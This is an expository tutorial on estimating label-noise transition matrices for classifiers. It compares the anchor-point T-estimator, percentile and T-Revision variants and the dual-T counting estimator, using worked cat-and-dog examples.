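# Estimating a label-noise transition matrix: fitted class probabilities versus counted labels

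## The transition matrix and why noisy labels alone do not fix it

A classifier is a program that sorts examples, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from a training set of examples labeled with their classes, and some of those labels are usually wrong. Crowdsourced workers make mistakes, and software that extracts labels from web pages or medical reports can misread ambiguous text. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are incorrect. A label-noise transition matrix describes these errors. Its rows are true classes, its columns are recorded classes, and each entry is the probability that an example from the row's class has the column's label.

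If we knew the true classes, we could estimate the transition matrix by counting. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) gives the formula for each entry as the number of class i examples labeled j, divided by the total number of class i examples. In practice the true classes are missing, so we have to estimate the matrix from the noisy labels. Even unlimited noisy examples do not determine the matrix without an added assumption.

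### Classifiers, labels and noise

For each example x, a modern classifier (usually a neural network) outputs one probability per class, and the probabilities sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. A network that outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) predicts class 1, and so does one that outputs (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), even though the probabilities are very different. Some estimators of the matrix use the probabilities, while others use only the predicted class.

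Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the average loss is lowest when the network's outputs equal the true probabilities of the recorded labels.

The clean label of an example is its true class, and the noisy label is the possibly wrong class that the dataset records. The clean class posterior is the list of probabilities of each clean label given the example's features (for a photograph, its pixels). The noisy class posterior is the same list for the noisy labels, and it is what a network trained on noisy labels approximates. The transition matrix T links the two:

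T_ij = P(noisy label j | clean label i).

Using a single matrix for a whole dataset means assuming class-dependent noise, where the chance of an error depends only on the clean class. Under this assumption, a blurred photograph of a cat is no more likely to be labelled "dog" than a sharp one, which is rarely exactly true. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) call the assumption standard and say that it works in practice even where the noise may vary between examples. However, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a substantial gap in the performance of transition-matrix methods on medical images between class-dependent noise and noise that depends on the individual image. Every step of the algebra below relies on the noise being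 class-dependent.

Notation differs between papers, which can cause mistakes. De Juan and colleagues put the clean classes in the columns, so their matrix is the transpose of the one above.

Now take 10,000 photographs, 5,000 of cats (class 1) and 5,000 of dogs (class 2), and suppose that the classes are perfectly separable: every photograph shows unmistakably one or the other. An annotator records the wrong class for 20% of each. Then 4,000 cats carry the label "cat" and 1,000 carry "dog", with the mirror image for the dogs, and

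T = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]].

The dataset contains 5,000 "cat" labels and 5,000 "dog" labels. These totals would be the same at a noise rate of 5% or 40%, so they can't be used to estimate T.

### From the clean posterior to the noisy one

An example can acquire noisy label j by way of any clean class. Summing over those routes gives

P(noisy = j | x) = Σ_i P(noisy = j | clean = i, x) · P(clean = i | x) = Σ_i T_ij · P(clean = i | x).

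The second equality uses the class-dependence assumption, which removes x from the first factor. In vector form, the noisy class posterior equals the transpose of T times the clean class posterior. For a cat in the running example, the clean posterior is (1, 0) and the noisy posterior is (0.8, 0.2).

The transpose is easy to omit by mistake because a symmetric matrix gives the right answer without it. If T = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.3, 0.7]] and the clean posterior is (0.6, 0.4), multiplying by the transpose gives (0.66, 0.34). Multiplying by T itself gives (0.58, 0.46), which sums to 1.04 and so is not a probability distribution. *Dual T* (2020), which introduced the dual-T estimator, writes the relation without the transpose, although its own definition of T_ij requires it.

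Anyone who knows T can recover the clean posterior from the noisy one if T is invertible, which is why people want the matrix. In loss correction, the network estimates the clean posterior, and the training code multiplies that estimate by the transpose of T before comparing it with the noisy label. Reweighting instead multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of the clean to the noisy posterior probability of its recorded label. In the running example, a correctly labelled cat gets weight 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a mislabelled cat gets weight 0. Some methods need only the noise rate, to decide how many examples to trust. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side, each of which picks the examples with the smallest loss for the other to learn from. The share of examples discarded rises to the noise rate over the first ten passes through the data. De Juan and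 colleagues add uses outside ordinary classification, including fair classification from biased data and training diffusion models that generate images. A wrong matrix can lower accuracy in all of these applications.

### Two matrices, one noisy posterior

When T is unknown, the noisy labels can determine at most the noisy class posterior. This posterior is the product of T and the clean posterior, and different pairs of factors can give the same product.

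Two different transition matrices can produce the same distribution of noisy labels, even for a single image. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) studies when the available data determine the matrix, a property called identifiability, and includes two such cases. In the first, the image is certainly positive and annotators flip 30% of labels in both directions, so the noisy label is positive with probability 0.7. In the second, the image is positive with probability 0.7 and annotators flip 10% of positives and 23.3% of negatives, so the noisy label is positive with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3, which is also 0.7.

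One might hope that a whole dataset would settle the matter, since all its images share the same T. It does not. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, construct a two-class dataset whose examples have a score z spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of a positive noisy label is 0.35 + 0.3z. Two accounts of that dataset fit equally well:

| Score z | Positive noisy label (observable) | Positive clean label, if 20% of labels are flipped | Positive clean label, if 10% are flipped |
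|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

More data sharpens the second column and never helps to choose between the third and the fourth.

Several noise rates are also consistent with the cats and dogs example, where the noisy posterior takes only two values, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Three explanations fit: a 20% noise rate with unmistakable animals, a 10% noise rate with photographs that are 87.5% likely to show the animal they seem to show, or a perfect annotator with photographs that are 80% likely to. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that every dataset has an explanation like the last one, in which the network outputs the noisy posterior and the matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All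 these explanations have the same cross-entropy on the noisy labels, so training does not favor the true one.

In general, if T = A · T′ for two transition matrices A and T′, then T′ and the clean posterior transformed by the transpose of A reproduce the noisy posterior exactly. In the cats and dogs example, every matrix that flips at most 20% of each class can reproduce the noisy posterior this way, and the true matrix is the noisiest of them.

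### Extra labels, extra structure

One solution is to collect more labels per example. Liu, Cheng and Zhang consider the hardest setting, in which every image may have its own matrix, and show that three noisy labels per image, drawn independently given the image and its clean label, are in general both necessary and sufficient to identify the matrix. Counting unknowns makes this plausible for two classes. The three unknowns for each image are the two flip rates and the probability of the positive class. Because the labels are interchangeable, two labels give only the frequencies of zero, one and two positives. These sum to one, so they provide only two free numbers, while three labels provide the three needed.

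If each annotator's matrix is the same for all images, two annotators can be enough. Hanada and Futami show this for examples that can be divided into two groups with different proportions of the two classes. Each group yields three frequencies (how often the first annotator, the second, and both answer "positive"), and the six frequencies determine the six unknowns: four flip rates and two class proportions. Without the groups, two annotators are not enough, but three informative ones are. These results hold only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true class, which is doubtful when a blurred photograph misleads all of them.

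The other solution is to restrict the form of the clean posterior. Zhang, Tian and Li assume that it follows a logistic regression on known, linearly independent features, and prove that the noisy labels then determine the noise rates. This is a strong assumption for photographs. Methods for image data more commonly restrict the clean posterior at only a few points.

### Anchor points

An anchor point of class i is an example that belongs to class i with probability one. Let x be such a point. Then

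If P(clean = i | x) = 1, every other term in the sum is zero, so P(noisy = j | x) = Σ_k T_kj · P(clean = k | x) = T_ij.

The noisy class posterior at an anchor point of class i is therefore row i of T. In the running example, every cat is an anchor point with noisy posterior (0.8, 0.2), which is the first row of T.

The assumption that each class has an anchor point also selects one of the candidate matrices, in effect the noisiest one consistent with the data. In the running example, only the 20% matrix allows anchor points. If the true noise rate were 10%, no photograph would have a clean posterior above 0.875.

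The anchor-point assumption selects a matrix whether or not it is the right one. In Hanada and Futami's dataset, the noisy posterior never rises above 0.65. Someone who treated the example with z = 1 as an anchor point would estimate a noise rate of 35%, although the true rate may be 20% or 10%. They could not detect the mistake from the noisy labels, because a 35% rate with a clean posterior equal to z also fits the data.

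Using the identity also requires knowing the anchor points and the noisy posterior at those points, both of which the proof takes as given. In practice, people usually pick as anchor points the examples to which a trained network gives its highest probabilities, and they have only an estimate of the noisy posterior there. De Juan and colleagues stress that a poor estimate at a single point can put a large error into the matrix.

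### Symmetric and pair-flip noise

To test an estimator, researchers need data whose matrix they know, so they take a clean dataset and corrupt it themselves. Two patterns dominate. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over all other classes. Pair-flip noise sends all errors of a class to one other class, which imitates annotators who confuse only very similar categories. With five classes, the first row of each matrix looks like this at the rates that Han and colleagues used:

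| Pattern | Noise rate | First row of T |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 50% | (0.5, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125) |
| Pair-flip | 45% | (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

Pair-flip noise is much harder to handle than symmetric noise, even at its lower rate. The correct label leads each wrong label by 37.5 percentage points under symmetric noise, but leads the one wrong label by only 10 points under pair-flip noise. Above a 50% noise rate, pair-flip noise makes the wrong label the majority, and no method can correct this without further assumptions. With two classes, the two noise patterns are the same, so the cats and dogs example fits both.

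A stated noise rate can be higher than the actual fraction of wrong labels, because some experimenters draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) correct for this in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. With ten classes, a nominal 20% noise rate produces only 18% wrong labels.

### Overconfidence and memorization

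One way a network's outputs can miss the noisy posterior that matters for T is overconfidence, where the predicted probabilities are more extreme than the true ones. The textbook definition, in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is confidence above accuracy, as when a model's predictions have 95% confidence but are right 80% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) documented the problem in a 110-layer image network, but it varies with network design. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that later work found Vision Transformers, a newer type of image network, tend to be better calibrated than older convolutional networks on data like their training data.

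Noisy labels make overconfidence worse. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama trained a small network on three overlapping clusters of points and found it significantly more overconfident with noisy labels than with clean ones. Many of the outputs after training on noisy labels could not have been produced by applying the true T to any clean posterior. In the cats and dogs example, no noisy posterior can exceed 0.8, but ordinary training does not enforce that limit. If the network outputs (0.95, 0.05) for a cat, the first row of the estimated matrix becomes (0.95, 0.05), and the estimated noise rate is 5% instead of 20%.

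Memorization means fitting individual noisy labels, including the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked it during training on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, after replacing 20% of the labels with wrong ones. After five passes through the data, the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. After 200 passes, it predicted the assigned wrong label for 98% of them, and its accuracy on fresh, correctly labelled images had fallen from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5%. Many methods rely on this order and use the network from the early phase. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted the noisy labels first when every training step used the whole dataset, both on arithmetic tasks and on MNIST.

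A network that has memorized its training set assigns nearly all the probability to each image's given label. For a correctly labelled cat, the output is close to (1, 0), so a row of T estimated from that output shows almost no label noise.

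## Reading the matrix from a fitted classifier

The T-estimator applies the anchor-point identity directly. The analyst trains a network on the noisy labels, finds an example of each class that looks like an anchor point, and copies the network's probabilities for that example into a row of the matrix. *Dual T* gave the method its name, but the idea came from earlier work on two-class problems, where the noise rates are the limits of the noisy posterior.

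### Noise rates as limits of the noisy posterior

Call the two classes positive and negative. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a positive example carries a negative label, and ρ₋ the probability that a negative example carries a positive one. The sum over clean classes becomes

P(noisy positive | x) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · P(clean positive | x).

If the two flip rates add up to less than one, the noisy posterior rises with the clean posterior. It can't fall below ρ₋ or rise above 1 − ρ₊, and it reaches both limits if the data contain an example that is certainly negative and one that is certainly positive. For the cats and dogs, the probability of the label "cat" runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so the flip rate is 20% in each direction.

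Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, used a special case of this. Their application was a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Such a database lists positives and no negatives, and many unlisted proteins belong in it. If "unlisted" counts as a noisy negative label, then ρ₋ is zero and the only unknown is c = 1 − ρ₊, the share of positives that carry a label. Elkan and Noto trained a classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled examples and proposed three ways to get c from its outputs on held-out data:

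- the mean fitted probability over the labelled examples;
- the sum of the fitted probabilities over the labelled examples, divided by their sum over all examples;
- the maximum fitted probability.

They preferred the mean because the maximum depends on a single example and so has a much higher variance. On artificial data with a true c of 0.2, the mean over 20 labelled examples was 0.193.

The mean needs a stronger assumption than the maximum, which needs only one anchor point. The proof that the mean equals c assumes that every labelled example is an anchor point, with a clean posterior of one. Where positives and negatives overlap, some labelled examples have a lower posterior and pull the mean below c. When both classes can be mislabelled, the mean fails even without overlap, because some examples labelled positive are negatives. Among the 5,000 photographs labelled "cat", 4,000 are cats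 with a noisy posterior of 0.8 and 1,000 are dogs with 0.2, so the mean is 0.68 instead of 0.8.

Two groups independently solved the case of errors in both directions. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, proved that each noise rate is at most the noisy posterior probability of the wrong label for every example, and equals the minimum of that probability over examples if anchor points exist. The inequality holds even without anchor points, so with an exact posterior the method can overestimate the noise but not underestimate it. They considered anchor points easy to find, since an example far from the class boundary probably has a clean posterior close to zero or one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, estimated the same rates from the range of the fitted posterior.

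Liu and Tao tried a probabilistic classifier such as logistic regression to estimate the class probabilities, found that it did not perform well, and turned to methods that estimate densities or their ratios. Menon and colleagues explained that the output of a linear logistic regression approaches 1 for examples far enough from the boundary, whatever the noise rate, so its maximum may be uninformative about the noise. They advised using a flexible model.

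### The algorithm for many classes

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes and to neural networks. Their procedure has become the standard form of the T-estimator:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels with an ordinary loss, and hold out some of the noisy data (Patrini and colleagues held out 10%) for validation.
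2. Choose the stopping point by performance on the noisy validation data, so that the network has not yet memorized wrong labels.
3. For each class i, search a pool of examples for the one to which the network gives the highest probability of noisy label i.
4. Copy that example's whole vector of probabilities into row i.

The pool needs no labels, so any examples from the same source can be added to it. Patrini and colleagues used the training and validation images together and found that a large pool noticeably improved the estimate. They then trained a second network with a loss corrected by the estimated matrix.

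The choice of validation measure in step 2 matters because classification error depends only on the predicted class. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), which introduced the T-Revision method discussed below, stops training at the lowest classification error on the noisy validation set. A network that outputs (0.8, 0.2) for every cat and one that outputs (0.97, 0.03) both match 80% of the cats' noisy labels, so they have the same error. Their average cross-entropy differs, at 0.50 for the first network and 0.73 for the second. Menon and colleagues recommended tuning on noisy data with a loss like cross-entropy, which is lowest when the probabilities are correct.

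### What the proofs cover

For two classes, the theory supports the whole procedure because the noisy posterior increases with the clean one. The example with the highest noisy posterior therefore also has the highest clean posterior, and it is an anchor point if the pool contains one.

For more than two classes, Patrini and colleagues proved only the anchor-point identity, assuming the network models the noisy posterior accurately. They did not prove that the highest-probability example is an anchor point. According to *Dual T*, the multi-class search works well in practice but has no theoretical guarantee.

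A small matrix shows how the search can fail:

| Clean class | Noisy label 1 | Noisy label 2 | Noisy label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct label is the most common one in every row, but label 1 is more probable for an anchor point of class 2 (0.45) than for an anchor point of class 1 (0.40). So even with a perfect posterior, the search for class 1 returns an example of class 2, and row 1 of the estimate becomes (0.45, 0.55, 0).

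The noisy posterior for label i is an average of the entries in column i of T, weighted by the clean posterior. If T_ii is the largest entry in its column, the noisy posterior reaches its maximum at an anchor point of class i, and only there. With two classes, this condition means that the noise rates add up to less than one. With C classes, symmetric noise satisfies it at any rate below (C − 1)/C, and pair-flip noise, in which each class flips into the next one, satisfies it below 50%. Most benchmark experiments stay within these limits, so they do not test what happens when the condition fails.

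One experiment by Patrini and colleagues crossed the limit. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, they relabelled 60% of each class as the next class in its group. Every column then has 0.4 on the diagonal and 0.6 from the neighbouring class, so the search picks the wrong class for all 100 rows. A network reached 68.4% accuracy when trained with the true matrix and 15.9% with the estimated one. Patrini and colleagues attributed the drop to the high noise and the small number of images per class, but the wrong picks would be enough to cause it even with unlimited images.

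### The case for the T-estimator

The T-estimator returns T exactly if the fitted posterior is exact, each class has an anchor point and the column condition holds. It requires training one network and searching its outputs once. It makes no assumption about which errors are common, so the same code handles symmetric noise, pair-flip noise and irregular mixtures.

Under these conditions, reading the matrix from a fitted classifier adds no bias of its own, so any error in the matrix comes from the fitted probabilities at the selected examples. As those probabilities approach the true ones, the estimate approaches T. In Liu and Tao's two-class analysis, it does so at the same rate as the fitted posterior. Proving convergence for an estimator that groups examples and counts their labels also requires showing that the groups correspond to clean classes.

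Patrini and colleagues reported that they could often recover a matrix close to the true one, and that small errors in it harmed the correction only mildly. Across their experiments, however, networks trained with the estimated matrix had a median accuracy 10 points below those trained with the true one, and they called the noise estimator the bottleneck of their method.

### Three sources of error

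The maximum of a set of noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose that every cat has a true noisy posterior of 0.8 and that the network's errors are independent and zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average over the 5,000 cats is then almost exactly 0.8, but the largest value is about 0.98, because it comes from a photograph with a large positive error. A larger pool makes this worse, although it is also more likely to contain an anchor point. In a real network, similar photographs have similar errors, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. Menon and colleagues recommended computing the extremes on a sample that the network has not trained on, and smoothing them by resampling.

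Overconfidence shifts the estimate in the same direction, but this error does not average out. Every true noisy posterior is a weighted average of the rows of T, so it lies in a region that Zhang and colleagues describe as having those rows as its corners. With three classes, the region is a triangle inside the larger triangle of all probability vectors. Ordinary training does not keep a network's predictions inside it. The T-estimator takes its corners from the most extreme predictions, so an overconfident network produces a triangle that is too large and a matrix with too little noise.

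This error carries over to the corrected classifier. A photograph that certainly shows a cat has a noisy posterior of (0.8, 0.2) if both diagonal entries of the true matrix are 0.8. If the fitted entries are 0.97 instead, the clean posterior that best fits this noisy posterior is about (0.82, 0.18).

*Dual T* argues that noisy posteriors are especially hard to fit because the network has to learn the annotators' random errors, which nothing in the image predicts, as well as the relation between images and clean classes. In an experiment on synthetic data, the fitted noisy posterior had a significantly larger error than a clean posterior fitted with the same number of examples. A different output layer can reduce the problem. For two classes, a single S-shaped unit followed by a learned rescaling can represent a posterior that levels off at 0.2 and 0.8, which is why Menon and colleagues built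 their networks from such units.

The remaining source of error is a lack of anchor points, which has the opposite effect. With an exact noisy posterior, the estimator returns L · T, where row i of L is the clean posterior of the example selected for class i. (*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* writes the product as TL, which fits the transposed convention.) If every selected example is an anchor point, L is the identity matrix and the estimate is T. If the most cat-like photograph is only 90% likely to be a cat, and the most dog-like photograph only 90% likely to be a dog, the estimated diagonal is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The estimated noise rate is then 26% instead of 20%, because it includes the ambiguity of the photographs as well as the annotators' errors.

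This error overstates the label noise and the other two usually understate it, so they can cancel. An accurate estimate on one dataset may therefore be partly due to luck.

### A percentile instead of the maximum

Menon and colleagues suggested replacing the maximum and minimum with the 99% and 1% quantiles, which are less sensitive to outliers. Patrini and colleagues adopted the idea for many classes, using the example at the 97th percentile of the probability of label i instead of the one with the highest. This worked well in most of their experiments. In the cats and dogs example, the method ranks all 10,000 photographs by their fitted probability of "cat", skips the top 300 and copies the row from the next one.

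The table compares the maximum, the 97th percentile and a plain average in three versions of the example. The true T₁₁ is 0.8 in all three versions, and the average is taken over the 5,000 photographs that look like cats.

| Situation | Maximum | 97th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors with standard deviation 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident network that outputs 0.97 for every cat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
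| Exact posterior, but photographs only 70–90% likely to be cats | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The percentile removes about half of the error in the first row, does not change it in the second and slightly increases it in the third. The average is best in the first row and worst in the third. The best choice depends on how much of the spread in the fitted values comes from the network's errors and how much from real ambiguity in the photographs. The noisy labels give only partial information about this.

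Noisy validation data can rule out a matrix that is too noisy, but not one that is too clean, since cleaner matrices fit the same labels equally well. Choosing a percentile therefore requires outside knowledge, such as a small set of correctly labelled examples or good reason to believe that a certain share of each class is unambiguous. Patrini and colleagues chose the 97th percentile in experiments where they had added the noise themselves and knew the true matrix, so it may not suit a dataset with unknown noise.

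The number of classes also matters, because the 97th percentile over the whole pool can fall on an anchor point of class i only if such points make up more than 3% of the pool. With ten equally common classes, more than 30% of each class would have to be anchor points. With 100 such classes, the condition is impossible to meet. In CIFAR-100, 3% of the 50,000 images is 1,500, but each class has only 500, so the selected image will nearly always belong to another class. Patrini and colleagues found that the percentile version performed very poorly on CIFAR-100 and went back to the maximum there.

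For Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, they obtained the matrix from 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a verified label, instead of using the T-estimator.

### T-Revision: correcting the estimate during training

T-Revision starts from the T-estimator's matrix and adjusts it during training. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* motivates this with a five-class example in which changing two entries of the matrix, for a total relative error of 2%, changes the predicted class. The two most probable classes are close in this example, with inferred probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28 under the true matrix, but real datasets contain many such cases.

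T-Revision first estimates T̂ in the usual way and trains a classifier with T̂ held fixed. It then replaces T̂ with T̂ + ΔT, where ΔT is a matrix of corrections that starts at zero, and trains ΔT together with the classifier. The loss is the reweighted one from the previous section, whose weights are ratios of clean to noisy posterior probabilities. The numerator of each ratio comes from the network's output, and the denominator comes from multiplying that output by the transpose of T̂ + ΔT. With the correct matrix and posterior, the average of this loss approaches the average loss on clean labels as the dataset grows. The argument for T-Revision is that a good matrix should make the loss on clean data small, so lowering the reweighted loss should improve the matrix. Training stops when the classification error on noisy validation data is lowest.

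This argument has a gap, because a lower reweighted loss need not mean a better matrix when ΔT can change. If every entry of T̂ + ΔT doubled, every denominator would double and the loss would halve, with no improvement in the classifier. Forcing each row to sum to one would prevent this, but the experiments did not include that constraint. The paper's theorem assumes valid matrices and bounds the difference between the reweighted loss on the training data and its expected value, not the distance between the revised matrix and T.

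In practice, the training steps are too small for the correction to grow much. The experiments used Adam, an optimizer that moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Two hundred passes over 45,000 images in batches of 128 could therefore change an entry by only about 0.035, so an entry of 0.97 that should be 0.8 would still be above 0.93. A change of that size can matter more on CIFAR-100, where 50% symmetric noise gives off-diagonal entries of about 0.005.

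To test the method without anchor points, the experimenters deleted the images with the highest estimated class probabilities before adding symmetric noise, 40% of each class on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error of the initial matrix rose, as the L · T formula predicts. Revision with the reweighted loss gave smaller matrix errors than revision with the forward-corrected loss of Patrini and colleagues in every setting tested. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise show the effect on the classifier, here trained with the forward-corrected loss:

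| Training images | Initial matrix | Revised matrix |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Likely anchor points removed | 39.3% | 44.6% |

Removing the likely anchor points lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Part of that loss comes from having fewer and harder images, since Co-teaching, which uses no matrix, also lost 1.3 points. Revision recovered 5.3 points, nearly all of the loss. But it added 5.8 points when the likely anchor points were present, so its benefit is not specific to missing anchor points. The paper's explanation is that the examples chosen as anchor points are unreliable in either case and that learning the matrix and the classifier jointly helps.

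The tests on synthetic data used only symmetric noise, so it is unclear how well an unconstrained ΔT would handle pair-flip noise, where most entries of the true matrix are zero. On Clothing1M, revision raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.2% with the reweighted loss. But the initial matrix came from the 50,000 images with verified labels, so this result does not show whether T-Revision can repair a matrix estimated from noisy labels alone.

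## Counting labels by predicted class: the dual-T estimator

T-Revision corrects the T-estimator's matrix by further training. The dual-T estimator instead multiplies that matrix by a table counting how often each noisy label occurs within each predicted class, which requires no second training run. *Dual T* presents the method as a way to avoid using the fitted noisy posterior directly as an estimate of T. The resulting matrix can replace the T-estimator's matrix in loss correction, reweighting or Co-teaching.

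### Why noisy probabilities are hard to fit

The motivation for the dual-T estimator is that a network fits noisy posteriors less accurately than clean ones. *Dual T* tested this on artificial data with two classes, each drawn from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. One class has mean 0 in every dimension and the other has mean 2. A small network with two hidden layers learned class probabilities from clean labels, labels with 20% symmetric noise, and labels with 45% pair-flip noise. With two classes, symmetric and pair-flip noise are the same, so the three sets of labels differ only in their noise rate. *Dual T* then compared the fitted probabilities with the true ones on 1,000 randomly drawn test points.

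In the cats and dogs example, a network trained on the noisy labels has to learn the probability 0.8. Each photograph is labeled "cat" or "dog", so the network can learn 0.8 only by averaging over many similar photographs.

The clean probabilities are unusually easy to estimate in this experiment. The centres of the clouds are about 6.3 standard deviations apart, so fewer than one point in a thousand lies closer to the wrong centre. The true clean probabilities are therefore almost always close to 0 or 1, and an overconfident network gets them nearly right. The same overconfidence causes a large error when the true probability is 0.8 or 0.55. The gap between clean and noisy labels could be smaller if the classes overlapped, although Zhang and colleagues also saw much worse overconfidence with noisy labels in their three overlapping clusters.

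### Splitting the matrix in two

The dual-T estimator introduces an auxiliary label Y′ for each example, the intermediate class, which takes the same values as the clean and noisy labels. For any choice of Y′, the rules of probability give

T_ij = Σ_l P(noisy = j | Y′ = l, clean = i) · P(Y′ = l | clean = i).

For an example of class i, the formula adds up the probabilities of receiving each intermediate class l and carrying noisy label j.

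The formula helps only if Y′ makes both factors easier to obtain than T. If Y′ is the clean label, the right factor is the identity matrix and the left factor is T, and if Y′ is the noisy label, the two are swapped. Either way, we still have to estimate T.

*Dual T* defines Y′ as a random label drawn from the network's output, so the probability that Y′ = l for an example x is the fitted probability of noisy label l. Suppose the network outputs (0.97, 0.03) for a photograph of a cat, where the true noisy-label probabilities are (0.8, 0.2). The output is wrong about the noisy label, but it gives the exact distribution of Y′ because it defines Y′.

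### The clean-to-intermediate table

The factor P(Y′ = l | clean = i) forms a table with clean classes as rows and intermediate classes as columns. The anchor-point identity applies with Y′ in place of the noisy label, so row i is the network's output at an anchor point of class i. That output is the true distribution of Y′, so *Dual T* concludes that the table has no estimation error if the anchor points are given.

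The conclusion holds only if the anchor points are given and Y′ depends on the photograph only through its clean class. Anchor points are rarely given, and a search that picks the wrong example puts an error into the table. *Dual T* acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the error is the same for both estimators, since they use the same search. A NeurIPS reviewer called the reliance on given anchor points the paper's main weakness. Under the second condition, the network should give about the same probabilities to every cat.

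The clean-to-intermediate table contains the same numbers as the T-estimator's matrix, but they have a different meaning. The entry 0.97 is a poor estimate of how often cats carry the label "cat", but it is the exact probability that the anchor point's intermediate class is "cat". The network's error therefore remains under the new definition, and the other table has to correct it.

### The counted table

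The factor P(noisy = j | Y′ = l, clean = i) depends on three classes, so with ten classes it has 1,000 entries. The dataset gives the noisy label and the network gives the intermediate class, but the clean class is unknown. *Dual T* therefore drops the clean class from the condition and uses P(noisy = j | Y′ = l), which has 100 entries and can be estimated by counting.

The clean class can be dropped without error if Y′ already contains everything the clean class could reveal about the noisy label, because the two conditional probabilities are then equal. This would be true if Y′ always matched the noisy label, but *Dual T* concedes that such a Y′ is hard to find and expects the mismatch to be the main source of error in the counted table. A second reviewer found the justification for dropping the clean class unclear.

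That reviewer proposed a simpler reading, in which the counted ratios correct the T-estimator's matrix for the network's overfitting. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the method as correcting the matrix with a normalized confusion matrix, meaning counts of examples by predicted class and label, with each row divided by its total. This reading doesn't depend on Y′, and it matches the computation exactly.

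### The algorithm

In the experiments of *Dual T*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the noisy examples for validation and train a network on the other 80%. Keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation labels.
2. Search the training examples for an anchor point of each class, as the T-estimator does, and copy the network's probabilities there into the clean-to-intermediate table.
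3. Assign each training example its predicted class. Entry (l, j) of the counted table is the number of training examples with predicted class l and noisy label j, divided by the number with predicted class l.
4. Multiply the two tables.

The search in step 2 always uses the maximum rather than the 97th percentile, because choosing a percentile requires outside knowledge. The T-estimator in the paper's comparisons uses the same rule.

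The validation examples help choose the network but are not counted. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so setting aside the validation images leaves 40,000 to count, or about 4,000 per predicted class. CIFAR-100 has as many images in 100 classes, so each predicted class contains only about 400. With 50% symmetric noise, each wrong label then appears about twice per predicted class, and many cells of the counted table are likely to hold 0, 1 or 2 examples. If the network never predicts some class, the formula divides by zero and that class's row is undefined.

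Counting on the training examples is risky because the network has already learned from their labels. If it has memorized them, the predicted class of every photograph equals its recorded label, so the counted table is the identity matrix and multiplying by it returns the T-estimator's matrix unchanged. The estimator relies on step 1 to stop training before this happens. Counting on the validation examples would avoid the problem, but there are only a quarter as many of them.

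Validation accuracy is a better criterion for the counted table than for the T-estimator. In the earlier example, the well-calibrated network gave every cat 0.8 and the overconfident one gave every cat 0.97, yet their accuracy was the same. The T-estimator's matrix differs between these networks, but the counted table is the same because it depends only on their predicted classes.

### The cats and dogs again

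Suppose the 10,000 photographs are the ones left for training after the split. The network is overconfident, outputting (0.97, 0.03) for every cat and (0.03, 0.97) for every dog, but its predicted class is correct for every photograph. The counts are as follows.

| Predicted class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Total | Row of the counted table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | (0.8, 0.2) |
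| Dog | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | (0.2, 0.8) |

The clean-to-intermediate table comes from the outputs at the anchor points and is [[0.97, 0.03], [0.03, 0.97]]. The first entry of the product is

0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.776 + 0.006 = 0.782.

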